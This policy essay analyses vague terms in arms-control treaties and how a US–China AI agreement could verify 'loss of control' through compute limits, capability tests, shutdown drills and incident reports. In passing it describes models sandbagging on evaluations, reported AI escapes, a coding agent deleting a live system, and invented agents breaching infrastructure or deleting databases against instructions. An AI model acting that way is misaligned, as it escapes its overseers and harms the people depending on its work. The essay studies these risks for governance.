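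Arms control and peace agreements offer better tests of these answers than AI does, because their outcomes are known.

### The "heavy" missile that nobody defined

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles, as part of SALT I (the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks). American negotiators worried most about very large Soviet missiles such as the SS-9. Article II of this *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" intercontinental missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the agreement doesn't define either word.

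The Americans had asked for a definition of a "heavy" missile, and the Soviet delegation had refused. On the day of the signing, the American delegation formally expressed its regret and announced its own definition, which counted as heavy any missile with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service. According to a State Department report printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the Soviet delegates made clear that they disagreed. Both sides therefore knew when they signed that they disagreed about the word.

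The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on a number when both wanted one. They promised not to "significantly" increase the dimensions of missile silos, and on the same day their chief delegates agreed that this meant no more than 10 to 15%. That left unclear whether a silo's width and depth could both increase by that much. A silo that is 15% wider holds 32% more, but one that is also 15% deeper holds 52% more. In 1979 the two governments capped the increase in volume at 32%.

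In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it replaced and could carry six warheads aimed at separate targets. The United States complained in early 1975, but the State Department concluded that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. The two sides left the question to the negotiations on a second treaty. An American paper from November 1975, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, still lists the definition of a heavy missile among the unresolved issues.

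The SALT II treaty (1979) defined a heavy missile as one that exceeds the heaviest light missile either side had deployed by the day of signing, in either launch-weight (the weight of the fully loaded missile) or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them). Treaty language reproduced by Law Insider identifies that heaviest light missile as the SS-19. After seven years, the United States had a measurable limit, but the limit allowed the SS-19, the missile Washington had complained about.

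Comparing only the odds of signing overlooks this drawback. While a term's meaning is unsettled, the party that reads it more loosely can build things that may then become the baseline for the precise rule. A laboratory or government could likewise deploy AI systems that a later definition would have to accommodate.

*Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that the undefined terms were deliberate and served Soviet strategic interests. The record of the Soviet refusal to accept a definition supports that. But American negotiators knew the terms were undefined when they signed, and they accepted this because they wanted the rest of the agreement, including a freeze on new silos.

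### A committee instead of a judge

The two governments also created a Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private at least twice a year from 1973. Sidney Graybeal, its American commissioner until 1976, told senators that the United States had raised eight complaints there. He listed five complaints by the Soviet Union.

Several of these disputes concerned vague wording. The treaty on missile defences, signed on the same day, banned testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning as a defence against ballistic missiles. When the United States objected that a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking missiles, Soviet officials denied any breach, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. The Soviet side objected to shelters that American crews put over missile silos during building work, calling them concealment. The United States said the shelters were for protection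 from the weather, but it reduced their size by almost 50% in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

Neither government admitted a breach, and no outsider decided who was right. The two sides worked out some of the meaning themselves. By 1977 they had confirmed that neither should use shelters that impede verification, though they still disagreed about the American shelters, and in 1978 they agreed on what testing "in an ABM mode" meant. These agreements are strong evidence against the claim that rivals need a judge. But the commission could not settle the dispute over the SS-19, where a concession would have required the Soviet Union to give up a major weapon instead of a radar test. A committee seems to work when the disputed activity matters less to a government than the agreement does.

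Graybeal told the senators that both sides must agree on what they are limiting, but he did not want every term defined. He said numerical criteria for "ABM mode" might have invited the Soviet Union to design around them, and he thought general wording often made it easier to challenge the other side. Precise wording did not end the disputes either. SALT II, which the Senate had never approved, allowed one new type of missile. When President Reagan abandoned the treaty in 1986, he cited Soviet violations that included a second new type, the SS-25, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Soviet officials called the SS-25 a modernised version of an older missile.

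The United States would probably not have been better off without SALT I, because the Soviet Union could then have dug new silos as well as deploying the SS-19. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* credits the two SALT agreements with bridging the period until the arms reduction treaties of the early 1990s.

### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972, has a different kind of open wording. It bans microbes and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not a tonne for use in bombs. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than a list of germs, it also covers organisms that nobody could engineer in 1972. However, the amount that counts as justified is vague, and the convention provides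 no inspectors to check it. A government that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official custodians, with the United States and Britain. In the early 1970s it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly under the cover of a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions the following year but could not prove them. In 1989 a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme, and in 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme.

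This case does not really support the critics of vague terms, because no reading of "peaceful purposes" includes putting smallpox in a missile. Soviet leaders broke the rule and lied about it rather than exploiting a second meaning. The failure was in verification, although the wording made verification harder. The same fermenters can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, so an inspector who found one would still have had to show what it was for. A promise to prevent the "misuse" of AI has the same difficulty, because a model that helps design a vaccine may also help design a pathogen.

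From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol in Geneva to add verification, and by 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare certain laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American biodefence programmes and companies. The talks collapsed, although many American allies still wanted a protocol.

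The American objections are in tension with each other. Visits too weak to reveal a weapons programme would probably not have revealed many secrets either, though a company could lose a valuable process to an inspector who learned nothing about weapons. Whatever the main reason, compliance with the convention still could not be checked after 26 years in force. That is a worse record than the climate convention's, under which governments took 23 years to agree on a temperature limit.

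### Minsk: who goes first

The agreements meant to end the war in eastern Ukraine fit the critics' argument most closely. In February 2015, while Russian and separatist forces were defeating Ukrainian troops at Debaltseve, the leaders of Germany and France brokered a second ceasefire deal in Minsk. Representatives of Ukraine, Russia and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) signed it, as did two separatist leaders.

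The *Package of Measures for the Implementation of the Minsk Agreements* (2015), usually called Minsk II, puts local elections before border control, though it is often described as leaving the order open. Under Article 9, Ukraine starts to regain control of its border on the day after local elections and has full control only after a political settlement. The negotiators left open everything that had to happen before the elections, above all when foreign troops would leave. The readings in the table follow *The Minsk Conundrum* (Allan, 2020).

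| Question | Wording of Minsk II | Ukraine's reading | Russia's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do foreign forces leave? | No date | Before the elections | It denied having forces there |
| When can elections take place? | After talks with local representatives, and by OSCE standards | Once the area is secure and Ukraine controls the border | Before Ukraine controls the border |
| When does Ukraine regain the border? | From the day after the elections | Before the elections | After elections and a political settlement |
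| How much self-rule does the region get? | "Decentralization", with details agreed locally | Slightly more than other regions | Enough to limit what Kyiv can do |

Ukraine's reading of the border terms goes against the plain words of Article 9. But Ukraine could argue from other articles that no election would meet OSCE standards while Russian troops were in the area. Kyiv Post reports that President Petro Poroshenko listed the withdrawal of foreign troops among the conditions for a vote. Russia could point to the sequence in Article 9. Each side could then refuse the next step and accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

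The vague terms on self-rule also let Russia demand more. In May 2015 the separatists published proposals, drafted under the direction of a Kremlin adviser, for the right to make agreements with foreign states and for a neutrality clause in Ukraine's constitution. Minsk II contains neither. As the Carnegie Endowment explains, Ukraine had to agree the details with the separatists, so Russia could present new demands through them.

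No trusted body could settle disputes over what Minsk II required. Russia sat in the contact group as a mediator, although its army had fought in the war. The agreement mentions no Russian obligations. The UN Security Council endorsed it, but Russia has a veto there.

Western diplomats looked for a compromise. Germany's foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, proposed a formula under which the region's special status would begin provisionally on election day. It would become permanent if OSCE observers judged the vote broadly free and fair, which gave a neutral body one decision to make. But the formula left Russian troops in place during the vote, and when President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed it in 2019, protests forced him to promise no elections until the troops left. In 2015, four law enforcement officers had died in riots in Kyiv over a much milder draft law.

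Chatham House's *Why Minsk-2 cannot solve the Ukraine crisis* (2022), published shortly before the full invasion, concludes that there was no middle way because Ukraine was either sovereign or not. If that is right, better drafting could not have saved the deal. Russia would not have signed a text with Ukraine's preferred sequence of steps, and no Ukrainian parliament would have carried out a text that clearly followed Russia's.

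It is much less clear whether Ukraine would have been better off with no text. In *When is ‘Enough’ Enough?*, Troitskiy includes Minsk among the cases in a chapter on how ambiguity can help to close a negotiation and even support a workable solution. Ambiguity certainly helped to close the Minsk negotiation. The ceasefire was never complete, but UN monitors counted about 2,000 civilian deaths in 2014 and fewer than 30 in 2019. Angela Merkel, who had brokered the deal as German chancellor, said in 2022 that it had given Ukraine time to become stronger. But Ukraine also spent seven years under pressure to make concessions on terms that its opponent kept expanding. Minsk II probably worked as a truce but failed as a settlement. Allan recommended in 2020 that Western governments treat it as a way to manage the conflict and stop looking for a compromise in it.

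### What 450 lawyers did with a new satellite

The SALT and Minsk agreements both had wording with a disputed boundary or a missing step. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) argues that general wording survives new technology better than vague wording or a detailed list.

His example is an 1885 ban on "horse-drawn carriages" in a park. The wording is clear but becomes useless when someone invents the car. A ban on "vehicles" covers cars automatically, because everyone agrees that a car is a vehicle. If the ban instead covered "large" carriages, visitors could argue indefinitely about whether a particular carriage was large, since both answers would be plausible. In international law, states may generally do whatever no rule forbids, so a new technology that falls outside a list is legal until governments amend the list.

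To test this, Canfil recruited 450 advanced law students and practising lawyers through national security law societies at five American law schools. About a third were not American, and 41% had practised law. They entered a writing contest with prizes of about $25,000. Each received a file set in 2039, when a treaty limits every country to 1,000 "restricted" satellites, and had to advise whether a new satellite counted as restricted. Canfil randomly varied three features of the file, making eight versions.

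| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| The satellite | An ordinary new model with a repeating orbit | A novel model whose path never quite repeats and depends on the gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun |
| The treaty's definition | Specific, with terms such as "planetary barycenter" (a centre of mass) | Imprecise, with terms such as "gravitational centerpoint" |
| The client | A neutral registration office | The government that invented the satellite and badly wants to launch it |

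The participants took the work seriously. Canfil had asked for half an hour, and the median participant spent more than two hours. He combined each person's answer and confidence into a score on a seven-point scale, where a positive score means the person judged that the treaty restricts the satellite.

With the specific definition, participants readily restricted the ordinary satellite (1.659) and strongly resisted restricting the novel one (−4.837). These figures are estimated effects, not average scores, and both are highly statistically significant. With the imprecise definition, participants tended to restrict both satellites. Advising the government that wanted to launch moved answers by only −0.272, which could easily be chance.

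Participants' reasons did vary with the client. Those advising the neutral office wrote more about the treaty's plain meaning, while those advising the eager government warned it about its credibility. Most lawyers who could have won a prize by pleasing their client told it not to launch.

This is good evidence that precise rules can fail when technology changes. It is weaker evidence about vagueness, which Canfil never tested by itself. His imprecise treaty had two general provisions and two vague ones, and he compared it only with the specific version. He reasons that the general provisions must have outweighed the vague ones, because vague terms should have made the participants' answers diverge. That is plausible, but a third version with only vague provisions would have tested it directly. The participants were also trained in American law schools and faced no government pressure to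 reach a particular answer.

Canfil adds two historical cases on chemical weapons. In the 1960s the United States used a powerful tear gas in Vietnam and argued that it was not covered by the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and anything analogous. Australia and Portugal were the only American allies that openly supported this reading, and in 1975 President Ford renounced the first use of such gases in war, with some exceptions.

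Canfil's other case is the Russian nerve agent novichok. He argues that other countries could not find Russia in breach of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, because novichok was not on the convention's list. (He also writes that Skripal died, but Skripal survived.) However, the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on the list. The list mainly determines what countries must declare and what inspectors check. Members updated it, and the changes took effect in June 2020. The case therefore suggests that a treaty can usefully combine a lasting general ban with a specific list that governments revise.

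For AI, this means that how broad a term is matters less than how clear it is what the term covers. A promise to report any AI system that enters the other country's computers without permission is broad, but it would still apply to a kind of agent that nobody has built yet. The word "serious" in a promise to report "serious" AI incidents is vague now and will still be vague later.

### Talk, but sign nothing

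Some critics conclude that governments should avoid signed texts altogether. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China* shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi. It welcomed talks between them but urged the United States not to sign anything, warning that an agreement rewards a side that does not keep to it while the other remains bound. R Street says a party could leave openly and build what it likes while the others are still organised around the old limits, or stay in and cheat secretly.

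R Street's example of secret cheating is the Soviet germ programme. The comparison is apt in one respect, since AI research is also hard to observe from outside. But R Street also implies that the convention held back the countries that complied. The United States had already given up biological weapons in November 1969, before the convention existed. President Nixon thought they added little to a country with nuclear weapons, and the United States would not have kept a germ arsenal even without the convention.

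R Street's example of open departure is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship tonnage. It allowed Britain and the United States five tons each for every three it allowed Japan. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and R Street argues that by then the remaining members had planned their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised.

The treaty's limits were not vague or especially hard to check, since navies can measure tonnage. R Street itself grants that they appeared to work for about a decade. Japan had to give two years' notice before withdrawing, so the limits applied until the end of 1936. For much of that time the United States did not build all the ships it was allowed, because Congress would not pay for them. The treaty was not a bad deal for Washington, since it held Japan to three-fifths of the American limit. Without it, Japan could have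 built as many battleships as it could afford from 1922.

The naval treaty is a better example of the risk of precision. It capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but did not cap the number of cruisers, and the main navies promptly began building cruisers of that size. Graybeal worried about this kind of designing around a limit.

R Street's argument is stronger for limits on what laboratories may build. If the United States slowed down under a vague promise and China did not, the gap between them could matter a great deal and be hard to prove. R Street says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because counting a model's parameters does not reveal what it can do. How far governments can check AI commitments by other means is a technical question.

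But the argument does not apply to every signed agreement. R Street recommends crisis channels and praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was established by a memorandum that both governments signed in June 1963. The memorandum specified the cables, the equipment and the languages. A warning channel does not require either side to stop building anything, so a country that uses it more honestly than the other gives up little. The channel also works better when both sides have agreed in writing on what to report, so a signed list of incidents would help the American duty officer.

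### False reassurance

A vague text might also do harm even if nobody breaks it. Voters and legislators who hear that leaders have agreed to keep AI "under human control" may assume that somebody has dealt with the problem and stop asking for rules. The worry is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it.

The most direct evidence comes from SALT I, where legislators apparently took reassurance from a unilateral US statement on heavy missiles that the Soviet Union had rejected. Graybeal recalled that when officials explained the agreement to Congress, there were indications that "our unilateral statement and other means were controlling" the problem. After the SS-19 appeared, someone in Congress asked him whether the missile at least violated the agreement as it had been described to them. By 1979 he was advising that unilateral statements "are not binding and cannot be relied upon".

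Even so, they kept pressing for more. When Congress approved the agreement in September 1972, it also adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that any future treaty give the United States forces equal to the Soviet Union's. The false comfort concerned one provision and ended in resentment. That resentment may have done more harm than the comfort did, since suspicion over SALT I made it harder to win support for SALT II.

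The test ban of 1963 is often cited as an agreement that relieved public pressure. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Protests faded as radioactive fallout declined, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. But people had mainly feared fallout, which the treaty greatly reduced, so much of their reassurance was justified. Because the treaty was precise about what it banned, it also shows that a partial agreement can weaken demand for a complete one even when its wording is clear.

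Climate policy offers some experimental evidence. In 2019 the behavioural scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported that Americans were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. Telling people how little the mild measure would achieve reduced this effect. If AI declarations work in the same way, signing a weak text is less dangerous than overstating what it achieves, as officials did in 1972.

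The evidence so far that vague declarations on AI breed complacency is mixed. The plan for shared risk thresholds disappeared between the Seoul and Paris summits, but the change of government in Washington explains that at least as well as complacency does. Two summits had produced declarations on catastrophic AI risks before California and New York passed laws on them in 2025, so the declarations did not satisfy legislators there. Nobody seems to have tested the effect on the public directly. A survey could do so cheaply by showing half its respondents the American and Chinese statements of September 2026, then asking all of them how much they want binding limits.

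## Turning the terms into commitments that can be checked

The United States and China could easily sign the clause "each party shall prevent loss of control of its AI systems", since both governments already say they want people to stay in control of AI. Checking compliance would be much harder, because an inspector would need answers to at least five questions, each of which has a modest answer and a demanding one.

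| Question | A modest answer | A demanding answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | The few most advanced models | Every AI system that anyone in the country builds or runs |
| Which event? | A system escapes and its operators cannot stop it | A system disobeys an instruction |
| What threshold? | Over $1 billion in damage | None, so harmless events count too |
| What evidence? | Each government's own report | Company logs and visits by the other side's inspectors |
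| Who judges? | Each government for itself | A joint commission or an outside panel |

The words "its" and "prevent" are also ambiguous. "Its" could refer to the systems a country's companies build or to the systems that run on its soil. A Chinese open-weight model on a rented server in Texas would count as China's under the first reading and America's under the second. "Prevent" could mean a promise of results, which a single escape would break, or a promise to take reasonable care. No developer can guarantee results, so governments would probably accept only the promise of care, and inspectors would have to check precautions instead of outcomes.

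Even a dollar threshold needs a rule about which losses count. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property under the bill. An AI system that only crashed the stock market might therefore cause no damage that the law counts.

Arms inspectors have often had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument shows whether an AI system is under control, so negotiators would have to choose something observable as a stand-in for control.

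### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators like it because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the law, shows that this total includes any later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, also used 10²⁶, combined with a training cost of over $100 million.

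A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but well below the Californian one. To reach 10²⁶ in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips, if each did 400 trillion useful operations a second. A site of that size is hard to hide, which is the main reason compute is attractive for arms control.

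Training compute does not measure whether people can stop a system. It is a proxy for capability, and an unstable one. Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer on each question, without adding to the training total. They also find ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take an eighth of that in two years, far below California's threshold.

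A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. California's legislators planned for this by having a state agency review the definitions every year from 2027. The agency must consider whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered, a question treaty negotiators would also ask.

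A compute limit would probably apply to more American training runs than Chinese ones, because American companies have more advanced chips. But checking compliance might hurt China more, because an inventory would show Washington which restricted chips Chinese laboratories have obtained and how well their domestic replacements work.

### Capability tests

A capability test checks whether a model can, for example, break into a network or copy itself to another machine. A high score is evidence that it can, but a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers didn't try hard enough, or that the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

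The EU code requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about, if necessary by retraining the model or giving it tools. Where appropriate, evaluators should have access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Companies must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

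Even a good test covers only the conditions its testers thought of. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. A test for dangerous capabilities would probably not have flagged the ability to delete files.

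These tests would currently burden the United States more than China. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without asking Beijing, while the leading American models stay on their developers' servers. To give China the same assurance, American companies would have to let Chinese evaluators use their models with the safeguards off. The results are also sensitive, since a rival could infer from a high hacking score what the other side's cyber forces may have.

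### Containment and shutdown tests

A shutdown drill is closer to what people usually mean by control. An inspector could pick a running job at random and time how long the operator takes to stop it. To check containment, testers could put a model in a sealed network with a few escape routes left as bait and count how often it uses one. Two governments could agree on a maximum shutdown time in seconds, or a maximum number of escapes per thousand runs, without agreeing on a definition of control.

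A model that never escapes in testing could still escape often in widespread use. If it makes no escape in 1,000 runs, testers can be 95% confident only that it escapes in fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000. At that upper limit, a company that ran a million such tasks a day would see about 3,000 escapes a day. The estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test as in it.

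A drill covers only the copies of a system that the operator knows about. It also shows only that people can stop the system, not that they would. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, operators check the agents' work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

Chinese developers would have more trouble with shutdown tests, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Both countries would have reason to keep the details secret, because an inspector who learns exactly how an operator shuts down a cluster also learns how a saboteur might do it.

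### Incident reports

Incident reports cover actual failures, but only those that somebody notices and decides to report. A company with good monitoring will report more than a careless one and look worse for it. A duty to report might burden the United States more at first, because its leading companies have already published accounts of escapes and its journalists and courts can uncover more. Detailed reports can also help attackers by revealing which defences failed.

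Outsiders can check for some signs of loss of control. Bollinger and colleagues used the literature and 14 expert interviews to compile 12 kinds of trace that an AI system outside human control might leave. They rate conversations posted by users as easy to collect and valuable. Evidence that a system has copied itself to other servers would be just as valuable, but is hard to find without a regulator's access to company data. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot use public sources to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

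They also wrote in June 2026 that they could not validate their methods because nobody had confirmed a real case. The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic became public a month later, so researchers could now test whether any of the 12 traces appeared before the companies disclosed the escapes.

### When solving one problem makes another worse

Compute seems the easiest of the four stand-ins to verify, but Daley (2026) explains why even that may be difficult in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the national security website War on the Rocks. He imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint body would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

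He mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make the next one worse. Suppose American monitors suspect that a large Chinese cluster is carrying out an undeclared training run. Satellite images and power consumption show that the cluster is busy, but not whether it is training a model or serving customers. The monitors therefore ask how the chips are connected, how heavily they are used and what data moves between them. American intelligence would also learn from the answers how quickly China can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

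To avoid this, China offers only weekly totals, which aren't enough to tell whether ten permitted runs were parts of one forbidden run. Senators who dislike the agreement point this out and demand more access, which leaves Chinese officials more worried about spying than they were at the start. Better analysis software doesn't necessarily help, because software that can find a hidden run in thin data can also find secrets in it. China would also have to consider what future software might extract from the data it hands over today.

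Technical work can help with part of this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which the monitor keeps a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of all the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre. If a question comes up later, the operator has to show that its declared work matches that traffic. This works only for data centres that the monitor knows about. There are many other ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and notes that a single source can list up to a hundred measures. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that published research on verification could also serve as a guide for evaders.

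Science also can't determine how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The ban needed inspections because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty that the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

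Daley shows how an agreement could unravel but does not show that it must. With the neutron detector for the SS-20, inspectors got the answer they needed and learned little else. Some monitoring needs no access, and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) copies a promise from Cold War treaties not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensing. It also cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's duty to protect commercial secrets as a precedent. Daley thinks such a duty is not enough and that the inspected country should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that researchers have shown how to limit leaks only in six narrow tasks, and not against a hostile state.

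He also assumes that both countries want to avoid surprises. A country that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to declare its training runs.

### Five incidents and two definitions

Daley's problem hardly affects an incident channel, because the country that sends a warning chooses what to disclose and lets nobody into its data centres. The difficulty is defining an incident. Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that the channel would be for "serious incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September texts contain no such qualifier. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements also left open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

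Suppose the two governments are choosing between two definitions. The narrow one borrows the damage threshold that Stix and colleagues use for "bounded" loss of control: an incident is an event in which an AI system gets out of its operators' control and does at least $1.4 billion of damage in the other country. The broad one borrows from the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and covers any AI system that acts contrary to its instructions. Five invented incidents then happen:

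1. An American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. Staff stop it after three hours, before it does any damage.
2. A Chinese company's agent corrupts scheduling software used by American railways, against its instructions. Staff need two days to stop it, and the delays cost $3 billion.
3. A Chinese military AI system mistakes an American naval exercise for preparations to attack. Chinese forces go on alert for an hour before an officer finds the error.
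4. An American airline's chatbot promises refunds that it was told not to give.
5. A Chinese start-up's coding agent deletes the company's own database after being told not to touch it.

The other country needs a warning if the incident is damaging it or if it could mistake the incident for a hostile act. That is true of the first three.

| Incident | Does the other side need a warning? | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
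|---|---|---|---|
| Port | Yes | Missed | Warning sent |
| Railways | Yes | Warning sent, but late | Warning sent |
| Naval exercise | Yes | Missed | Missed |
| Refunds | No | No alert | False alarm |
| Database | No | No alert | False alarm |
| Total | 3 | 2 missed, no false alarms | 1 missed, 2 false alarms |

The narrow definition does not cover the port case, in which China is most likely to suspect an attack. It does trigger a warning in the railway case, but late. If the losses build up evenly, they pass $1.4 billion after about 22 hours, and until then the American railways have to work out for themselves what is happening. A damage threshold is therefore a poor trigger for a warning, though it is useful for deciding who pays afterwards.

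Neither definition covers the naval exercise, because the system followed its instructions but was wrong. This case is also the most likely to lead to shooting.

The table makes the broad definition look better than it is, because trivial malfunctions are far more common than serious ones. If there are 4 incidents in a year that the other side needs to know about and 4,000 that it doesn't, the broad definition produces about 11 alerts a day, of which about one in a thousand matters. The duty officers would soon stop reading them. Stix and colleagues warn that without a workable definition of loss of control, people may raise false alarms over minor events and also fail to recognise early signs of a real loss of control.

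How cautious an officer should be depends on how bad each error is. If missing a needed warning is 100 times as bad as sending a useless one, the officer should send a warning whenever the chance that the other side needs it is above about 1%. If it is only 10 times as bad, the threshold is about 9%. Two governments that agreed on the definition could still weigh these errors differently.

A list of events would work better than either definition. The governments could promise to report any AI system that enters computers in the other country without permission, disrupts an essential service there, or causes either side's forces to go on alert by mistake. This list covers all three serious incidents and neither of the trivial ones. That proves little, because the list was written with those five cases in mind, but it still shows that negotiators can define what to report without using the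 term "loss of control".

### How the EU and California use the term in law

The EU code and SB 53 both mention loss of control, and companies can comply with either without a precise definition of it. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. For each of four specified risks, including loss of control, these companies have to work out how it might arise, analyse it, and compare the result with limits that they set and justified beforehand. If the risk is too high, they add safeguards and assess it again. A regulator can check whether a company did this work properly without deciding whether anyone has lost control of a model.

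| | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "loss of control" | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Not defined |
| Duty to assess it | Throughout a model's life, with a full assessment before release | Large developers must publish a framework, follow it and summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| What triggers a report | Listed harms, such as a death or a serious cyberattack | Loss of control that causes death or injury, and three other kinds of incident |
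| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Company secrets | The regulator must keep them confidential | Companies may redact what they publish but must keep the full version for five years |

After the port incident, the agent's company would probably have five days under the EU code to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but under SB 53 it might not have to report anything, because nobody was hurt. SB 53 also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

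This matters for the channel between Washington and Beijing because a government can only warn the other about what it knows. American and Chinese officials might agree to warn each other within an hour, but an American company following either text could take days to tell anyone.

The European duties are enforceable because a regulator backs them. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and the EU's AI Office gained its main enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

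A company that disagrees about what "reliably" means can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, and the judgment would guide everyone else. In California, the attorney general can seek civil penalties. According to the California State Senate's press release on the state's law, it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems.

Companies can give secrets to a regulator because it is neither a competitor nor a foreign army, and they can't avoid its oversight without giving up a large market. These conditions don't hold between the United States and China. Neither government would let the other's officials fine its companies, and either could withdraw from an agreement.

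Even a regulator with these powers can miss things. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July incident from "a company blog post". The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The drafters of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the office's safety unit.

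The two governments could still use the same method. Each could promise to require its own companies to assess the risk of loss of control, test their shutdown procedures and report listed incidents within a day, rather than promise to prevent loss of control. The other government could confirm that the requirements exist by reading the law. It would be harder to check from abroad whether companies obey it, but independent audits would help. China's state broadcaster has already called for third-party audits of American companies, and an Illinois law will require them for frontier models from January 2028.

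### Adding precision in stages

Negotiators can settle all of this in stages. Before the September dialogue, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank Center for American Progress, proposed that the two governments define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, starting with a narrow definition and widening it over time. The phrase comes from China's state broadcaster. The paper also recommended an "AI red phone", a working group and a joint statement by the presidents. Neither government has published such a definition.

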